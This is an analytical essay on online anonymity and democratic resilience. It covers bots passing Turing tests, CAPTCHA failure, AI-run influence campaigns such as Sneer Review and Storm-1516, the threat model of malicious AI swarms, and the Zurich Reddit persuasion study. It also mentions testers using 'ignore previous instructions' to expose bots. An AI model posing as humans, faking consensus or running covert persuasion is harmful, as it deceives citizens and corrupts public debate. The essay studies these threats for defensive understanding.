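# Online anonymity and democratic resilience when bots pass as human

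## What anonymity means online and why human-like bots strain it

A person is anonymous online when nobody relevant can tell which person is behind a message. The internet's early designers let people take part without giving their legal names, and as Adler, Hitzig and colleagues point out in *Personhood credentials* (2024), this lets people under oppressive regimes speak without fear of retribution. Anonymity has also always let one operator run many false accounts. For most of the internet's history, somebody had to write each post and keep each invented character consistent. Software can now do both, and readers often cannot tell its text from a person's. In response, governments, companies and researchers have proposed ways to check who or what is behind an account. Much of the dispute over those proposals concerns people who have good reasons to withhold their names.

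### Anonymous to whom?

Suppose a municipal worker believes the mayor steered a paving contract to a relative and wants to say so in public. Four parties might learn her name: her readers, including the mayor; the platform that carries her post; the state; and, if she uses a digital credential, the issuer (the body that checked her and granted it).

Suppose the worker posts a single message on a board that requires no account, using software that hides her internet address. Readers have only the text. The platform has neither her name nor a useful address, so the state has little to demand from it, and no issuer is involved. She is anonymous to all of them, although how safely depends on how many other people could have written the same thing. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) treats anonymity as relative to a particular attacker and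 a particular set of people. Hansen, in a related draft for internet engineers, writes that anonymity requires a set of people who potentially share the same attributes. If the worker quotes a memo that went to five colleagues, her set has five members and the mayor can question each of them.

Pseudonymity means speaking under a lasting name that is not one's legal name. The worker opens an account as "Lamplighter", and over two years her readers learn that Lamplighter is usually right about budgets, but they still don't know her real name. The platform holds her email address and the internet addresses she connected from, which may identify her, and the state can try to obtain both with a court order.

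Now suppose the platform had asked for a scan of her identity card before opening the account. Lamplighter would look the same to readers, but the account would be traceable, meaning the platform or the state could tie it to a legal identity but the public could not. If an outside company checked the card, it might also be able to name Lamplighter, depending on the records it keeps. A data breach, or an official willing to help the mayor, could reveal who she is.

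Unlinkability is a separate property, which means that observers cannot tell that two actions came from the same person. Lamplighter also writes in a cycling group and in a forum for people with a chronic illness. If she uses one name for all three, a patient reader can, without help from any platform, combine her shift pattern, street and diagnosis until only one employee fits. Using separate names that nobody can connect prevents this.

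Some credentials aim to provide unlinkability through cryptography. A personhood credential proves that its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. With one, the worker could show the town forum that Lamplighter is a real human. The issuer, perhaps a tax office, would know her name because it had checked her identity, but it would not know where she used the credential. The forum would receive a pseudonym that works only there. Adler and colleagues require the credential to remain unlinkable even if the issuer and the forum pool their records. None of the four parties could then identify Lamplighter from the credential, though her email address or a careless detail might still give her away.

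### One operator posing as a crowd

The forum cannot tell whether Lamplighter's forty critics are forty people. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many separate participants to gain influence. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper about networks of computers that share work without a central server. Such networks copy a file to several machines so that one hostile machine cannot destroy it, but this protection fails if one machine is posing as all of them.

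Without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a newcomer can prove that it is distinct only by performing a task that a single participant could not perform twice. Douceur showed that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system will admit can still pass as ρ participants, so a server with the power of a thousand cheap phones can pass as a thousand phones. That bound also assumes that the system tests everybody at once. If it tests newcomers one at a time, the attacker can pass, free the resources and pass again, without limit. Letting established members vouch for new ones does not help much either, since enough false members can vouch for any number of others. Social platforms admit people one at a time, and they want to admit people with very few resources.

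The number of accounts matters because platforms and readers both treat it as a rough count of people. Platforms use votes and likes to help decide which posts to promote, and readers use follower totals and long comment threads to judge what their neighbours think. An operator who runs two hundred accounts praising a local paving contract may succeed without convincing anyone that the contract was free of corruption, as long as residents who doubt it conclude that they are alone. Security researchers call each of these accounts a sockpuppet because it appears to belong to an independent person who either does not exist or does not operate it.

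Digg, a site where users submit links and vote them up or down, shows what happens when votes become unreliable. It closed its relaunched service in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026), only a few months after opening it to the public. According to Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'*, spammers arrived within hours, and the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, admitted that the company could no longer trust the votes or the comments. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and brought in outside vendors. In a statement quoted by Pulse 2.0's *Digg*, it wrote that without trust in the votes, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on." The early spammers had a commercial motive, as they wanted to exploit Digg's standing in Google's search results, but the same accounts could have promoted a political candidate.

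### Whether people can still tell

The need for human labour used to limit this kind of deception. How much that limit has weakened depends partly on whether software can converse like a person, and there is fairly direct evidence on this. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in its original three-party form. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, without seeing either, and then says which is the human. An interrogator who guessed at random would give the machine a win rate of 50%.

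In the study, 284 undergraduates and paid online workers played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, significantly more often than they picked the real person. The figure was 56% for Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and 23% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA's low score suggests the interrogators were paying attention. A machine can score above 50% because interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of a human, and a real stranger may not fit that idea well.

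Both successful models were told to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With only a minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. This is a real limit on what the model could do unaided, but it offers little protection against anyone willing to write a paragraph of instructions.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of the study, added a trial with games of fifteen minutes instead of five, with 205 new participants and 396 games. GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who would judge well. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried commands such as telling the partner to ignore its previous instructions, but few did so, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

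Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be a harder test because it has less training data and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. They ran 36 games in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial Finnish as a sign of humanity were wrong more often than right. The model had also written its own role instructions from a description of the experiment, so models may already depend less on a human prompt-writer than Jones and Bergen found. With 36 games, the study could have missed a modest ability to detect the machine, but it would have shown a reliable one.

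Knowing the person may not be much protection either. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system that imitated one co-author from ten years of private messages, and had it chat with that co-author's friends and colleagues, who chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. Twenty rounds are too few to distinguish this result from guessing, so it is best read as a first hint.

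Bots are still easier to detect in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues correctly distinguished people from machines about 73% of the time. Nine AI models did worse on the same task, averaging 45%.

All these experiments probably overstate how well ordinary readers can spot bots. An interrogator knows that a machine is present and can question it at length, whereas somebody scrolling through a thread about a paving contract reads two sentences from a stranger and moves on. Platforms are better placed than readers to detect bots because they can see when accounts post, where they connect from and which of them act together. The experiments did not test that kind of detection, which matters most against AI swarms, groups of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities that coordinate with little human direction.

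### Why CAPTCHAs stopped working

For about 25 years, websites have relied on an automated Turing test called a CAPTCHA. It is a puzzle, such as distorted letters or a grid of street photographs, that people should find easy and software hard. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that leading AI models solved several existing types between 80% and 100% of the time. They argue that even a 50% pass rate is a critical failure in a security setting.

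Results vary with the test conditions. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% on clean web pages, and the runner-up averaged 74%. The models did worse when the page was cluttered or the test also checked their movements and clicks. Liu and colleagues designed new puzzles that people solved nearly all of the time and models less than 10% of the time. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both papers, and earlier generations of puzzle also looked safe at first.

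The companies that sell these checks have largely moved on from puzzles. Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* explains that current systems look at whether a request comes from a genuine device, what else has come from the same internet address, how the visitor moves around the page and what the browser's cookies record. In April, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presented Google's successor to reCAPTCHA, which runs such checks in the background and responds to suspicious activity with a QR code meant to bring in a human.

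This is a problem for Lamplighter. A check on her device and browsing history gives the checker material for linking her visits, whereas a check on what she can do reveals almost nothing about her. The tools she uses to hide her IP address can also make her look like a bot. Neither kind of check shows how many people are behind a group of accounts. One person can pass the same check a hundred times for a hundred accounts, which is the problem Douceur identified with testing newcomers one at a time.

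### What the checks are supposed to protect

Democratic resilience is the capacity of public debate and elections to keep working under manipulation, and it includes citizens' ability to criticise those in power. In the mayor's town, if two hundred invented residents can drown out the real ones, the council can no longer learn from the debate what the town thinks. But if the only way to stop them is a register that could identify Lamplighter, she will probably keep quiet about the contract, and the town will lose information it needs. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they fear identification or punishment. A measure can reduce manipulation while also discouraging criticism, so a fall in the number of fake accounts does not by itself show that the measure has made a democracy more resilient.

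The main measures differ in what they ask of a user and in who learns the answer:

- Real-name laws, such as the one South Korea adopted in 2007, require a user to prove a legal identity to the platform or a checking company, and the state can obtain it from them.
- Unmasking laws ask nothing at sign-up, but let a court or an agency order the platform to hand over what it knows about an account, so that the state or the person who complained learns the name.
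- China's identity-linked internet requires a user to register a legal identity in order to get online or to post, and the state can learn who is behind an account.
- Location and history labels ask the user for nothing new, since the platform works out an account's country or past from its own records and shows it to every reader.
- Bot disclosure laws require the operator of an automated account to declare it, and readers learn that they are dealing with software, though not necessarily whose.
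- Personhood credentials ask a user to prove to an issuer that she is a person who does not already hold one, after which the platform learns only that a person holds the account.
- Age checks ask a user for a document, a face scan or similar evidence, and the platform or a checking company learns whether she is old enough and sometimes a good deal more.
- Digital identity wallets ask a user to keep official credentials on her phone and release single facts from them, and the platform learns those facts alone if the design works as intended.

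## How AI-run influence campaigns work and what they have achieved

An influence campaign is a coordinated effort to change opinion or behaviour while hiding who runs it. The mayor's allies could run one to defend the paving contract, and a foreign intelligence service could run one before a national election. Both would have to get accounts, invent personas for them, join conversations, post and reply, check whether anyone responded, and replace the accounts that platforms remove. AI has made the writing very cheap, but it has helped much less with reaching people who will believe it.

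### A campaign step by step

An operator can register accounts or buy them from dealers, at prices that depend on how hard each platform makes registration. AI mainly helps with running the accounts afterwards. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Getting accounts still takes money or labour, though some operators hold a great many. In August 2026 X identified about 200,000 accounts in a Chinese bot farm. About 200 of them were posting content against AI, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. That is one account in a thousand, so the campaign was either a sideline for the farm or an early use of accounts held for later.

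Each account then needs a character. A human writer with fifty invented residents has to remember which one has a bad knee and which one hates the bus company, but a language model can read such details from stored notes before every post. OpenAI's June report, *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), describes operators who probably worked from China, wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds. Some of their characters were Chinese immigrants who cheered on an influencer critical of the United States. Operators may not need a company's chatbot for this. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in character, where no AI company could see them. A model cannot give an account a past, however, so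 an account with a good biography but no friends or history still looks new.

An influence campaign needs local knowledge to enter a community. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to map social networks, pick out promising groups and tailor appeals to each group's beliefs and cultural cues. Models perform worse in many African languages than in English because they have less data to learn from, and even grammatical text may misuse a phrase that has a particular meaning in a local conflict. Operators can work around this by hiring local people or writing in a regional or colonial language. The shortage of data also weakens automated moderation and fact-checking, so speakers of small languages are less protected than the models' poor performance would suggest.

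In influence campaigns, AI has changed posting and replying the most. An operation tied to China, which OpenAI named "Sneer Review", used ChatGPT to write both posts and the comments underneath them, so a thread seemed to have drawn interest before any real reader arrived. It also generated comments criticizing a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, and then a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

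In theory, AI could also transform how influence campaigns measure audience response. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe agents that run millions of small trials, keep the wording that draws the most engagement and spread it immediately. The measurement that investigators have seen is more routine. Sneer Review's operators had ChatGPT write a performance review of their own operation, and the June 2026 group used it to extract usernames and format data for worksheets.

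Finally, platforms remove accounts. In July 2026 X deleted 42,000 chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). An operator can use a model to write a replacement character in seconds, but loses the old account's followers and reputation. AI companies also ban operators, who can then switch to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some already use different models for different parts of their work. A government can also block the platform. Uganda lost access to Facebook after the company suspended government-related accounts during the 2021 election.

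Distribution is the main constraint on AI-run influence campaigns. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in Michigan Public (2024) that AI had increased the volume of material and improved translation, but that an operator without a credible way to reach people would still struggle. The cases that followed can be used to test this prediction.

### What would make a campaign a swarm

A campaign can use a lot of AI without being an AI swarm. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

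1. It maintains persistent identities and memory.
2. It coordinates towards shared objectives while varying tone and content.
3. It adapts in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to human responses.
4. It operates with minimal human oversight.
5. It can deploy across platforms.

The second property most worries people who look for coordinated accounts, because older detectors search for accounts that behave too much alike, such as by repeating one slogan. A swarm defending the paving contract might instead pose as a retired engineer who explains the price of asphalt, a shopkeeper who dislikes the mayor but thinks the bid was fair, and a parent who only wants the potholes filled. If a real resident raised an awkward fact, the engineer could answer it that evening, and the others could repeat the answer in their own words over the following week.

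The result would be what Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call synthetic consensus, which is central to their case. People form opinions partly by looking at what their peers seem to think, but a crowd's combined judgement is informative only to the extent that its members judge independently. Residents who count two hundred voices as two hundred judgements are badly misled when there is really only one. Some of them then repeat the view sincerely, so the crowd comes to include real people. The paper also lists other harms, including mass harassment of critics and the flooding of the web with text that future AI models will learn from. It presents all these harms as conditional, with much depending on how platforms rank posts and on whether people move to smaller groups or to news outlets they trust.

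In their October 2026 paper, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. The paper shares a lead author with the earlier warning, and the team has no obvious motive to play the threat down. They divide AI-enabled campaigns into four levels. At the first, people use AI to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, many accounts keep distinct characters, but people still direct them. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the team treats as speculative, agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves.

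Sneer Review and the data centre campaign fall on the first two levels. The October paper predicts that the next step will be a hybrid, in which AI writes messages in bulk and in many versions, while people provide strategy, local knowledge, access to accounts and an established reputation. For example, an influencer could pick one of thirty AI drafts, change a few words and post it under their real name.

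The absence of evidence for AI swarms is weaker evidence against them than it would be elsewhere, because a good swarm would be hard to detect. Researchers are also losing the data they would need to look for one. DiResta (2026) raises this problem in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, which discusses a different claim, that Ukrainian strikes had silenced Russian bots. Still, the operators who did get caught were using AI to polish reports and tidy spreadsheets. If anyone has fully automated an influence campaign, the practice does not seem to have spread to most other operators.

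### Whether a fake crowd changes minds

The best-known study of a real influence campaign found very little effect. Eady and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) examined the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran fake American accounts on Twitter before the 2016 US presidential election. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the election campaign and compared the change in each person's views with the number of Russian posts that might have appeared in their feed, based on posts from the accounts they followed.

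One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian posts. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, saw the most. Posts from news organisations and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

A survey of that size could miss a small effect, and it did not cover the Russian accounts on other platforms. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout may not capture, and they attribute part of its weakness to the cost and slow pace of human labour. AI removes much of that cost, but the agency struggled largely because few people followed its accounts, and writing more posts does not fix that. A stronger reason to doubt that 2016 is a good guide is that platforms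 now fill feeds with posts from accounts users never chose to follow. An operator who can fake enough early engagement may therefore get the platform to show its posts to people who don't follow its accounts.

There is good evidence that early engagement influences later engagement. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor took about 100,000 comments on a news-sharing site and gave a random selection of them one false upvote as soon as they appeared. Those comments' final ratings were about 25% higher on average than those of comments left alone. False downvotes had no similar lasting effect because other users tended to correct them. The experiment measured votes on comments, not changes in political opinion, but it shows that a single false vote can distort a signal that platforms and readers rely on.

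#### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with several million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a mark called a delta to commenters who shift their view. Some of the comments were generic, while others drew on the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a second model from the person's earlier posts.

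In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. They also wrote that, over four months, forum members had never raised the suspicion that the accounts were using AI. The second result may matter more because the first is easier to explain away. ChangeMyView attracts people who have asked for counterarguments, and many ordinary commenters are not trying very hard, so the comparison makes the AI look more persuasive than it is.

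The dispute began after the researchers told the forum's moderators about the completed study and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had consented to take part. The AI accounts had also claimed human identities and experiences, including those of a male victim of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers answered that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that a person had checked each comment before it was posted, and that the public needed to know what malicious operators could do. The university's ethics commission had called the project exceptionally challenging beforehand and advised the team to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university issued the lead researcher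 a warning, and the team decided not to publish.

The researchers were right that a laboratory cannot reproduce this setting. But their method meant subjecting the forum to roughly what they were warning about, and members who came to argue with people had a fair complaint. Other universities are unlikely to repeat the study soon, so better evidence on covert persuasion will probably have to come from real campaigns or consenting volunteers.

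#### Persuasion with volunteers

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues in December 2025, reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The most persuasive setup moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training models to persuade and instructing them to use many facts and pieces of evidence increased persuasion the most, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

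That result counts against the idea that swarms will win by studying each target. It suggests that an operator would gain more from making many plausible factual claims, some of them false, than from knowing personal details such as a resident's bad knee.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested whether AI models could change people's views of candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points out of 100 towards her, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. The models were less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. The American effects are small, but close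 elections are decided by smaller shifts, and the effects compare well with those measured for campaign adverts.

In both studies, people had agreed to spend several minutes in conversation with the persuader, whereas a sockpuppet has to get someone scrolling past to stop and engage. Each participant also faced one openly persistent advocate and no crowd, so the experiments tested the effect of argument but provide almost no evidence about the effect of false consensus. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) similarly concludes of the field as a whole that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

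### Changing the subject

Persuasion may be the wrong measure of an influence campaign's success. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents stories and passes them to sympathetic influencers until real people repeat them. They describe their results in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that the operation has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence.

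The researchers followed 11 false stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, over a year and a half. Most accused him or his wife of an extravagant purchase, which made the stories easy to trace. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before one story claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on the brand's jewellery. The researchers could therefore measure a story's spread by the share of posts naming Zelenskyy that also contained a distinctive word such as "Cartier". In the week after a story appeared, it made up about 8% of all discussion of him on X, on average.

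A keyword count includes posts that mock or debunk the story, and it cannot show whether anyone believed the story. Linvill argues that whether people believe it doesn't matter. A campaign that gets people talking about Zelenskyy's supposed jewellery has displaced some other subject, and politicians who watch the discussion may conclude that their voters care about the story. Eady and colleagues looked for changes in opinions and votes, so they would not have detected this effect.

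Fake accounts are only part of the campaign. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, the operation builds a false claim with AI personas and forged documents, then spreads it through bots, pro-Kremlin influencers and fabricated websites. Some of its stories have been viewed millions of times, and the European Digital Media Observatory found that Western politicians had sometimes spread them further. JD Vance, the US vice-president, repeated one, according to Meduza (2026).

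### Borrowed credibility

Several operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 had also gone beyond simulating a crowd. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned Russian accounts in August that were promoting the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community in Israel. The institute listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, none of whom had heard of it. Much of the academic work on its website appeared to be copied.

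Two more came in October, named "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Dark Clark was a Russian effort in Latin America, aimed mainly at damaging Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators set up a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region, ran it through an invented identity and recruited local people to do the research. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that much of what the centre published was their own honest work. Separately, the operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

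Bogus Bylines was an Iranian campaign whose operators posed as seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen mostly small and midsize outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

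That contrast within a single operation is some of the most useful evidence available, because the same people tried both routes with the same tools. Across the campaigns too, OpenAI found that efforts to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those built on fake social accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Some of the claimed successes, including a response from a member of the European Parliament, come from the operators' own reports to their superiors, which they had reason to exaggerate.

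Comment campaigns elsewhere have mostly done badly. OpenAI gave its lowest impact rating to an operation of Chinese origin that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. The operation stayed on one platform, and most of its posts attracted little or no visible engagement. OpenAI judged that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Nimmo's 2024 prediction has held up well in these cases.

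However, OpenAI sees only the people who use its products, and those it catches may be the careless ones. It also has an interest in some of these stories, since campaigns against data centres and claims about stolen ChatGPT data threaten its business. Some influence operations are also domestic. Tom's Hardware describes an American news site, The Wire by Acutus, which it links to a political fund associated with OpenAI. The site published 94 articles through an automated system whose bots used fake bylines when asking real people for quotations.

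### The November 2026 midterms

People familiar with American intelligence said that Russia, China and Iran were all trying to influence the US midterm elections on 3 November, and that Russia was the most aggressive (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). Foreign operators had used chatbots to plan large campaigns elsewhere, but it was unclear whether they were doing so for the midterms. Researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics from earlier elections (Bond, 2026, *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*).

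The clearest case is a video from 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. The video, which was probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its falsehoods. A voter who asked one of those tools about Talarico could have received the accusation from a seemingly neutral source.

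Domestic political advertisers also used AI, often without disclosing it. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in emphasizing American disorder, but the count comes from the Wesleyan project.

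These accounts describe what operators and campaigns tried, but they do not show an effect on turnout or on any election result. Finding one will be harder than it was in 2016. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reports that researchers have less access to platform data and that the Trump administration has scaled back federal work against foreign disinformation.

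### Which harms need many fake accounts

False consensus, inflated votes and likes, and harassment staged to look like spontaneous public anger all deceive people about how many people are involved. These tactics fail if the operator can appear as only one person. The evidence is also most uneven for these harms. Researchers have shown that false votes attract real ones and that AI can go unnoticed in a forum for months, but most of the comment campaigns that investigators have exposed found no audience.

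The more successful operations needed few accounts or none. Seven fake journalists reached a dozen outlets. The researchers in Latin America were real people who would have passed any bot or identity check. The Talarico video needed one upload and help from two chatbots. Even the upload may be unnecessary, because chatbots can pick up false claims directly from websites. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of them. The study deliberately chose subjects that mainstream news had barely covered, so the usual rate will be much lower, but checking accounts would not have changed the result.

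Storm-1516 combines bots with people who post under their own names. The bots help a story spread at the start, and then influencers and politicians carry it to millions of people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues are concerned about swarms, but they also write that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information. A rule of one account per person could remove the two hundred invented residents who praise the paving contract, but it would not stop the mayor from telling the same lie from a publicly known account.

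## What anonymity protects and what it costs

The mayor can defend the paving contract under his own name because nobody can sack him for it before the next election. Lamplighter, the municipal worker who suspects him, could lose her job within a week if she used hers. Much of the case for anonymous political speech rests on this difference in power. Critics object to what other people do with the same anonymity.

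### A leaflet in Ohio

In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others only the words "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school district official who supported the tax told her that Ohio law required a name and address on campaign literature, and she came back the next evening with more leaflets. Five months after the tax passed on its third attempt, the same official filed a complaint, and the state elections commission fined her $100.

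In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against Ohio's requirement that campaign leaflets be signed. The majority held that a law burdening core political speech must be narrowly tailored to serve an overriding state interest. Ohio argued that names help voters judge a message, but the Court replied that readers learn very little from the name of an unknown private citizen. It took Ohio's concern about fraud and libel more seriously, though the state already had laws against false campaign statements, and the signing rule also covered leaflets like McIntyre's, which nobody had accused of being false.

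The Court distinguished Ohio's law from a federal law it had previously upheld, which makes people report campaign spending. It reasoned that a spending report reveals less about a person's thoughts than a leaflet does, and that disclosure in elections between candidates deters people from buying favours. Justice Ginsburg added that a state might still require a speaker to disclose its identity "in other, larger circumstances". The ruling therefore protects one person handing out leaflets much better than a company that pays for a campaign.

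Justice Antonin Scalia (1995), dissenting in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, pointed out that every state except California had a law like Ohio's against anonymous campaign leaflets, as did Australia, Canada and England. He argued that people who must sign a document are less likely to lie in it, and that a signing rule is easier to enforce than a ban on falsehood because an official can see at once that a leaflet has no name on it. He expected anonymity to encourage mudslinging and dirty tricks, such as a tasteless attack on one's own candidate meant to make voters blame the other side. He would have exempted people who could show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals, but McIntyre had shown no such fear and had meant to sign all her leaflets.

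That exemption would suit an organisation with a lawyer and a record of past attacks, but it would suit Lamplighter badly because she would have to prove the danger before speaking, and to officials she may not trust. The majority also noted that wrongdoers can sign a false name, which is a stronger point now that software can invent residents in bulk.

McIntyre's case was easier than the ones platforms face. She worked alone, apart from some help from her son and a friend, yet her unsigned leaflets suggested a group of parents. Still, readers were unlikely to mistake one stack of leaflets for a mass movement. An operator with two hundred accounts also misrepresents how many people are speaking, but on a scale that neither side of the Court had to consider.

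Two decades later, Kaye (2015), the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression, made a broader case for anonymity. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, he argued that encryption and anonymity protect people while they form opinions as well as when they voice them. For some people, a private search may be the only way to explore their religion or sexuality. He concluded that governments may limit these protections only through narrowly drawn laws and in exceptional circumstances. His report binds no state, but some courts have reasoned similarly, including the South Korean court that struck down a real-name law in 2012.

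Kaye accepted that criminals and bullies use the same tools, but he noted that police have other methods, such as wiretaps, location tracking and data-mining. His argument is stronger for terrorism than for harassment, since police are unlikely to wiretap someone for sending abusive replies.

### How fear of identification silences people

A simple comparison can describe a chilling effect. Let *V* be how much a speaker values speaking, *p* her estimate of the chance that she will be identified and punished, and *L* the harm the punishment would do her. She speaks if *V* is greater than *p* × *L*.

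Suppose losing her job would cost Lamplighter $60,000, and posting about the contract is worth $300 to her. If she thinks posting carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing her job, the expected loss is $60 and she posts. If a new identity register raises her estimate to one in a hundred, the expected loss is $600 and she keeps quiet, even if the mayor has never punished anybody.

She responds to the risk she perceives, so a rumour of surveillance can silence her as effectively as actual surveillance. Her *V* also leaves out most of what the town would gain from learning about an inflated contract, so she will give up sooner than her neighbours would want. But the mayor cannot sack a foreign operator, no local court can reach him, and he can replace a lost account, so his *L* is close to zero and a higher *p* hardly affects him.

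The best-known attempt to measure a chilling effect compares Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. In a 2016 article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", over 32 months. Average views were almost a fifth lower after the disclosures. To allow for existing trends, Penney also fitted separate lines to the months before and after June 2013 and measured the gap between them. This showed an immediate drop of more than 30%, or just under 25% without the article on Hamas, whose readership had soared during two conflicts in Gaza.

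Wikipedia's total English traffic also fell by about 15% that month, so the general decline leaves around 10 percentage points of the drop in traffic to the terrorism articles unexplained. Penney compared these articles with ones on domestic security agencies and on infrastructure, topics few people would worry about being seen reading about. Neither group showed a statistically significant fall in his main comparisons.

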